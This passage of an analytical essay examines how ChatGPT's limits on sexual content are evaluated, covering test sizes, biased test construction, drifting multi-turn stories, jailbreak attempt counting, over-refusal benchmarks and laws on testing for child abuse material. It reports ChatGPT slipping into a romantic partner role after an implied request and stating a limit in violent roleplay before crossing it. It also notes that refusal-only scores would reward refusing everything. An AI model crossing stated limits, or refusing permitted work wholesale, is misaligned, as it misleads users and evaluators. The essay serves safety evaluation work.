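| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 91.4 | 92.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.4 | 96.6 | 98.4 |

Earlier cards recorded a decline over several Instant models, but the May update raised both main sexual-content scores by more than 15 percentage points. Whatever had weakened these limits was evidently fixable, at least while the policy still barred erotica by default. Some of the gain then disappeared. OpenAI found Sol significantly worse than the June model on sexual content in general, but not significantly different on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model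 to keep graphic erotica from reaching users.

That second finding is weaker than it sounds. The card does not give the number of test conversations, but each score should be a whole number of passes divided by that total, which limits the possible totals. If OpenAI graded each conversation once, the smallest test that could produce all six scores for sexual content has 268 conversations, of which Sol would have failed 23 and the June model 8. No single small total exactly fits the scores for minors, but about 116 conversations comes close, with 9 failures for Sol and 7 for the June model. In a test of that size, even an increase from 7 failures to 14 would not be statistically significant. Larger tests could have produced the same percentages, so this is only an inference. If it is right, the category with the strictest rule has the smaller test, and even a perfect score would be consistent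 with a failure rate of about one in 39 on such prompts.

OpenAI builds its test around cases that earlier models handled badly, which can also make a new model look better than it is. If two equally reliable models each failed on a different 1 per cent of requests, a test made only of the old model's failures would give the old model zero and the new one about 99 per cent.

Scores from different cards are also hard to compare. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant each score about 3 points higher on sexual content here than in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI says it uses the latest version of each older model and that its policies, graders and test data change over time.

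OpenAI has also replaced these models since August, so the August scores may not describe the models people use now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has a section on users under 18, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further addendum for GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October.

None of these scores measures wrongful refusal, so a model that refused every message would get 100 per cent in every column. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI does plot the rate of handling harmful requests safely against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Those are the right two quantities to compare, but the chart covers sensitive topics in general, and the legitimate requests presumably don't include erotica, because the policy doesn't treat it as legitimate by default.

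### Why single replies miss a drifting story

A story that moves towards a forbidden category over fifteen instalments may contain no single request that would fail a test. OpenAI's ordinary benchmark uses conversations, but the earlier messages are fixed, and the model under test writes only the last reply, which is the only one that counts. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model stops when given a story that has already drifted, but not whether it would have steered the story there itself.

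OpenAI uses a better method to test for problems with mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user responds to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently, and the grader checks every reply. The company says this helps to find problems that emerge only in long conversations. It has published no such test for sexual content, though the method seems well suited to stories that gradually drift into forbidden material.

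OpenAI would need to score these conversations differently for erotica. It reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so a model that wrote fourteen acceptable instalments and then a forbidden one in every test conversation would score 93 per cent. The share of conversations with no violation would be more informative. Even if 99 per cent of replies comply, about 18 per cent of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one violation, assuming errors are independent.

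The simulated users would also have to ask for harmless changes, such as a new setting or a quarrel that the characters resolve. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing to continue any story after the tenth instalment, even when the request was acceptable.

Persistent users need a different measure because they can keep trying after a refusal. In its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI gives an automated attacker a number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. A model that gives way 1 per cent of the time would withstand 50 independent attempts only about 61 per cent of the time. The fixed set of attacks in the Astra card covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. The card also describes conversations in which no single message reveals the user's harmful intent, but these concern self-harm and violence.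 OpenAI therefore already has most of the methods an adult mode would need, but it has not published results from applying them to sexual fiction.

Even a realistic simulation can fail to predict how a model will behave with real users. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in the simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. It also tried to forecast changes in disallowed content for GPT-5.6 by simulating the model's deployment. Forecasting would be harder for an adult mode, because once people know that erotica is available, they will ask ChatGPT for things they don't ask for now.

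### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

The best recent outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media. Its staff were already testing ChatGPT when OpenAI announced the teen version, so they could run the same prompts before and after. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and the second from 25 August to 28 September. They used roughly 2,000 prompts in each round, on accounts registered to people aged 13 to 17, mostly with default settings.

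ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both rounds, stated the limit and changed the subject. The test covered the whole product, including the filters that OpenAI leaves out of its own benchmarks, so its results are closer to what a teenager would experience.

ChatGPT enforced its limits less reliably when the request was less direct. It turned down a user who wanted to kiss it, but when a tester asked whether it was cheating on them, which assumed a romance, it answered as their partner. An adult mode would face the same problem with a character whose age is implied.

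In violent roleplay, ChatGPT sometimes stated a limit and then crossed it. In one case it declined to act out a scene with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence. A test that searches replies for refusal phrases, as some research on over-refusal does, would have counted this as a refusal. Anyone testing an adult mode should therefore grade the whole reply.

A perfect record on sexual roleplay is encouraging, but the test was too small to rule out rare failures. Even if all 2,000 prompts in the second round had asked for sexual roleplay, and not all did, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one in 670, with 95% confidence. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between rounds, and that it did not measure how closely its raters agreed. Some of its funding comes from the AI industry, including makers of products it evaluates, though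 it says it keeps full editorial control.

The testers wanted ChatGPT to refuse all sexual roleplay with teenagers, so they had no reason to ask whether it could write permitted erotica for an adult. The test therefore produced a perfect record but did not measure how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses permitted requests.

### Benchmarks for over-refusal

Researchers have also built public tests for the opposite error, refusing safe requests, but they designed these for ordinary chatbots. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Current models answer most of the safe prompts without trouble, but XSTest is still useful for detecting damage from new training.

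OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts. Language models rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones, and other language models checked whether each rewritten prompt was safe to answer. The benchmark's "sexual" category is better suited to testing whether a model will discuss sex than whether it will write erotica, because the checking models would probably have rejected a request for an explicit story.

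Later benchmarks are broader or more realistic. *FalseReject* (2025) contains about 16,000 prompts, across 44 categories, that look harmful but have a reasonable, safe interpretation. MS-XSB (2025) extends XSTest's approach to multi-turn conversations. None of these benchmarks seems to pair erotica that a model should write with similar stories that it should refuse.

Everyone can agree that a question about killing a computer process deserves an answer, but the right response to a request for erotica depends on the company's rules and on who is asking. A benchmark for an adult mode would therefore have to supply the written policy and the user's verified status with every request. It would also need several people to label each pair, because the cases that matter most are often ambiguous. Results for the cases where the labelers disagreed would have to be reported separately, since a model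 could otherwise lose points for siding with a reasonable minority.

### Legal limits on testing

Sexual content involving children is the most important forbidden category and the hardest to test lawfully. Producing or possessing sexual images of children is a federal crime in the United States, and the law has traditionally made no general exception for people testing whether a model can make them. Each successful attack on an image generator might therefore be a crime, so a company can hardly run thousands of them.

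This obstacle is smaller for OpenAI's planned adult mode, which was to produce only text. The main American and English child abuse material offences cover images, so any text a model wrote when it failed a test would not normally be illegal to possess. Obscenity law still leaves some risk, for example if a company sends the stories to outside reviewers.

Other countries are stricter about text. Canada's criminal code also covers writing that mainly describes, for a sexual purpose, unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18, and Australian federal law also covers descriptions. Canadian law provides a defence for acts that have a legitimate purpose connected with science, among other fields, and pose no undue risk of harm to minors. That defence might protect a careful safety test, but a company would be relying on a court to agree. An international company would have to consider where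 its testers and graders work, as well as where it is headquartered.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child abuse material. It also wanted these testers to be able to check for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The change would help most with image generators, where the law had been the main barrier to testing. It would not specify how many text failures are acceptable or require companies to publish their error rates.

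Developers can avoid some of the unpleasant material by testing less directly. They can stop a reply after its first few words, which usually show whether the model has refused, though this would miss a model that declines and then writes the content anyway. An automated grader can score a full reply and delete it without anyone reading it, but someone still has to check the grader's accuracy. Developers can also measure spillover with adult characters and lawful subjects, assuming that limits concerning minors weaken in a similar way. OpenAI's scores for the two sexual categories have tended to move together, which gives this assumption some support, but not enough to replace direct tests.

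OpenAI bans users who try to generate sexual content involving minors, so an independent researcher who tests this limit without permission may lose their account long before reaching 3,000 prompts. For now, only OpenAI and the testers it authorises could measure how often an adult mode wrongly complies, using as many prompts as the rule of three requires.
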